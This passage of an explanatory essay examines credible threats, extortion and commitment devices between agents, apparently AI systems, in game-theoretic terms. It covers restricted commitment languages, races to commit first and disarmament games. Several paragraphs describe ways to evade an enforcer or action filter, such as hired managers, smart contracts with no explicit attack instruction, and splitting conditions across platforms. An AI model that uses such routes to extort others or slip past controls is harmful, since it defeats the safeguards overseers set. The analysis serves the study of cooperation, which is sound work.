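A restriction built into the arbitrator doesn't affect the other methods. Row could hire a manager who loses 3 points for not responding to a refusal. The manager would lose less by attacking, even if they otherwise shared Row's payoffs. An enforcer who checks only agreements between Row and Column would see this as an ordinary employment contract.

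Reputation can also work if Row expects to meet many other agents. Row gets 2 points fewer from attacking a defiant Column than from defecting. If the attack persuades a later agent to give in, Row gets 5 from that agent instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. One success makes up for the lost points, and a second puts Row ahead.

Row could also use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. Row deposits 3 points and gets them back only if Column cooperates or Row attacks. Losing the deposit would work like a fine for breaking its word, which makes Row's threat to attack believable. The contract contains no instruction to attack, so a filter on actions would have nothing to block. The platform could ban contracts with such conditions, but Row could use another platform or split the conditions among several contracts.

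Leskelä suggests that threats may still be harder to make credible than promises, because many ways of verifying a commitment need the other side's help, and the target of a threat has little reason to provide it. If Row expects Column to ignore its commitments, Row gains nothing by threatening, because Column will defect and Row will have to attack and get −1. Column has to establish that it ignores commitments before Row makes one, since ignoring a real threat leaves Column with −3.

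Simple automatic devices are an exception, because others can easily understand them. Leskelä observes that these devices are well suited to destructive threats but may be unable to express complicated trade agreements. Agents with only such devices may therefore find it easier to threaten each other than to trade.

### If only one agent accepts the restriction

Suppose Column can use only the restricted language, while Row can also commit to Attack. If Row commits first, its extortionate threat works and Column gets 0.

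But if Column commits first to defect whatever happens, the threat no longer works. Row gets −1 by attacking and 1 by defecting, so it defects. Column can do better still by committing first to cooperate only if Row does.

| What happens | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Row commits first to its threat | 5 | 0 |
| Column commits first to defect whatever happens | 1 | 1 |
| Column commits first to cooperate only if Row does | 3 | 3 |
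| Row makes its threat and Column its conditional offer, neither having seen the other's | −1 | −3 |

If neither player sees the other's choice before deciding on a commitment, Column would do better not to commit. If Row has made the threat, Column gets −3 with a conditional offer and 0 if it stays free to give in. If Row has offered to cooperate, Column gets 3 either way. Row therefore has a reason to make the threat if it is fairly confident that Column hasn't committed.

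Column is therefore protected only if it commits first, but Row gains 2 extra points if it gets its threat in first. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to commit first if such systems come into use. For example, an agent could flood the network with messages so that the operator doesn't receive anyone else's commitment in time.

### Who would give up the ability to threaten?

Now suppose Row and Column are equally likely to commit first, and whoever goes second sees the other's commitment. An unrestricted agent that goes first makes the extortionate threat, while a restricted one offers to cooperate if the other does. The table shows their average payoffs, with Row's first.

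| | Column accepts the restriction | Column refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Row accepts the restriction | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| Row refuses it | 4, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Deciding whether to accept the restriction is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by refusing whatever the other does, but both do better if they both accept than if they both refuse. The solution is again a conditional commitment: "I will accept the restriction if you do." Each agent then has to be confident that the other has no hidden way to make threats.

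An agent that is likely to commit first may reject the restriction. If Row would commit first 80% of the time, Row averages 4 and Column averages 1 without the restriction, while both get 3 with it. Row would refuse unless Column paid it at least 1, and Column would be willing to pay up to 2. In this example, Row accepts without payment only if it would commit first less than 60% of the time. Paying agents to give up threats also encourages them to acquire threats before negotiations begin, as when the factory built a dirty plant in order to be paid for not using it.

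Leskelä argues that non-aggression principles would benefit participants on average, because extortion destroys value. But an agent that expects to make most of the threats won't agree just because participants gain on average. Agreement may be easier before anyone knows who will have the advantage. Leskelä suggests that AI laboratories could help set up an arbitrator early, when developers might not yet know whose systems will be strongest.

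Another approach is to let strong agents keep their advantage. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, two countries dispute part of a seaway. Each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. The countries agree to write their choices on paper instead of acting on them, and then to carry out the lottery they arranged in advance for that pair of choices. Some lotteries let one country take the whole seaway, an outcome worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other.

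| Written choices | Payoffs if they had acted on them | Average payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both make announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so neither country has a reason to choose differently. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last case, but their formula gives −4, which an equal chance of joint control and war would produce.) A country that expected to get 5 by sending its navy still gets 5, so it has no reason to object. The other country gains 2 but gets less protection than under the no-harm rule, and the agreement still includes some chance of war.

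### Disarming step by step

Agents could also give up harmful actions altogether. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) models two players who take turns permanently giving up actions, then play the game that remains. One example adds an action called Painful to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
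| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

By default, both players defect and get 1. Suppose Row gives up Defect. If Column still defects, Row's best move is Painful, and both get 0.5. Column therefore gives up Defect too, since both then cooperate and get 3.

Row has only given something up, but its first step works as a threat because Column gets less than its default payoff if it refuses to follow. Without Painful, the plan would fail, because Column would keep defecting and get 4. Players using the restricted language can reach mutual cooperation without the threat.

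When players can give up only whole actions, deciding whether disarmament can lead to a given outcome is NP-complete, even with three rounds. If they can instead gradually lower the maximum probability of taking an action, they can reach any feasible payoffs above their minimax levels. This is another folk theorem that depends on punishing anyone who stops disarming, so it also covers outcomes that leave a player worse off than under the default.

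*Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) studies players who give up weapons, which removes every plan that would have used them. Suppose each player has a weapon that gains its user 1 and costs the other player 2. Both use it and get −1. If one player destroyed its weapon, the other would keep its own and get 1. But suppose each also has a second weapon that costs the other player 2 and gives its user nothing. The first player can then destroy its profitable weapon, wait for the other to destroy both of its weapons, and then destroy its remaining one. If the other refuses, the first player can use its remaining weapon and leave the other with −1.

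Gradual disarmament makes the second weapon unnecessary. Suppose the players take turns destroying a tenth of their remaining profitable weapons. If the process stopped after the first cut, the player who made it would get −1.1, only slightly less than before. The other would get 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is still worse than the 0 that both approach by continuing. Small steps therefore let players disarm without a threat to punish refusal. However, nobody would have a reason to take a step they knew was the last, so Deng and Conitzer suggest ending the process at random.

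Both papers assume that nobody can take back what they have given up, and Deng and Conitzer leave rearmament to future work. Rearmament could be a serious problem for software agents, which might restore a deleted ability from a backup.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) examines the problem in a version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for disbanding their armies. If they all wait until the last turn, nobody has time to rebuild, but they earn points only for that round. Disbanding earlier earns more, but one player could then rebuild its army and seize the others' undefended territory. Disarming early therefore still depends on the others' ability to threaten that player with coordinated punishment.
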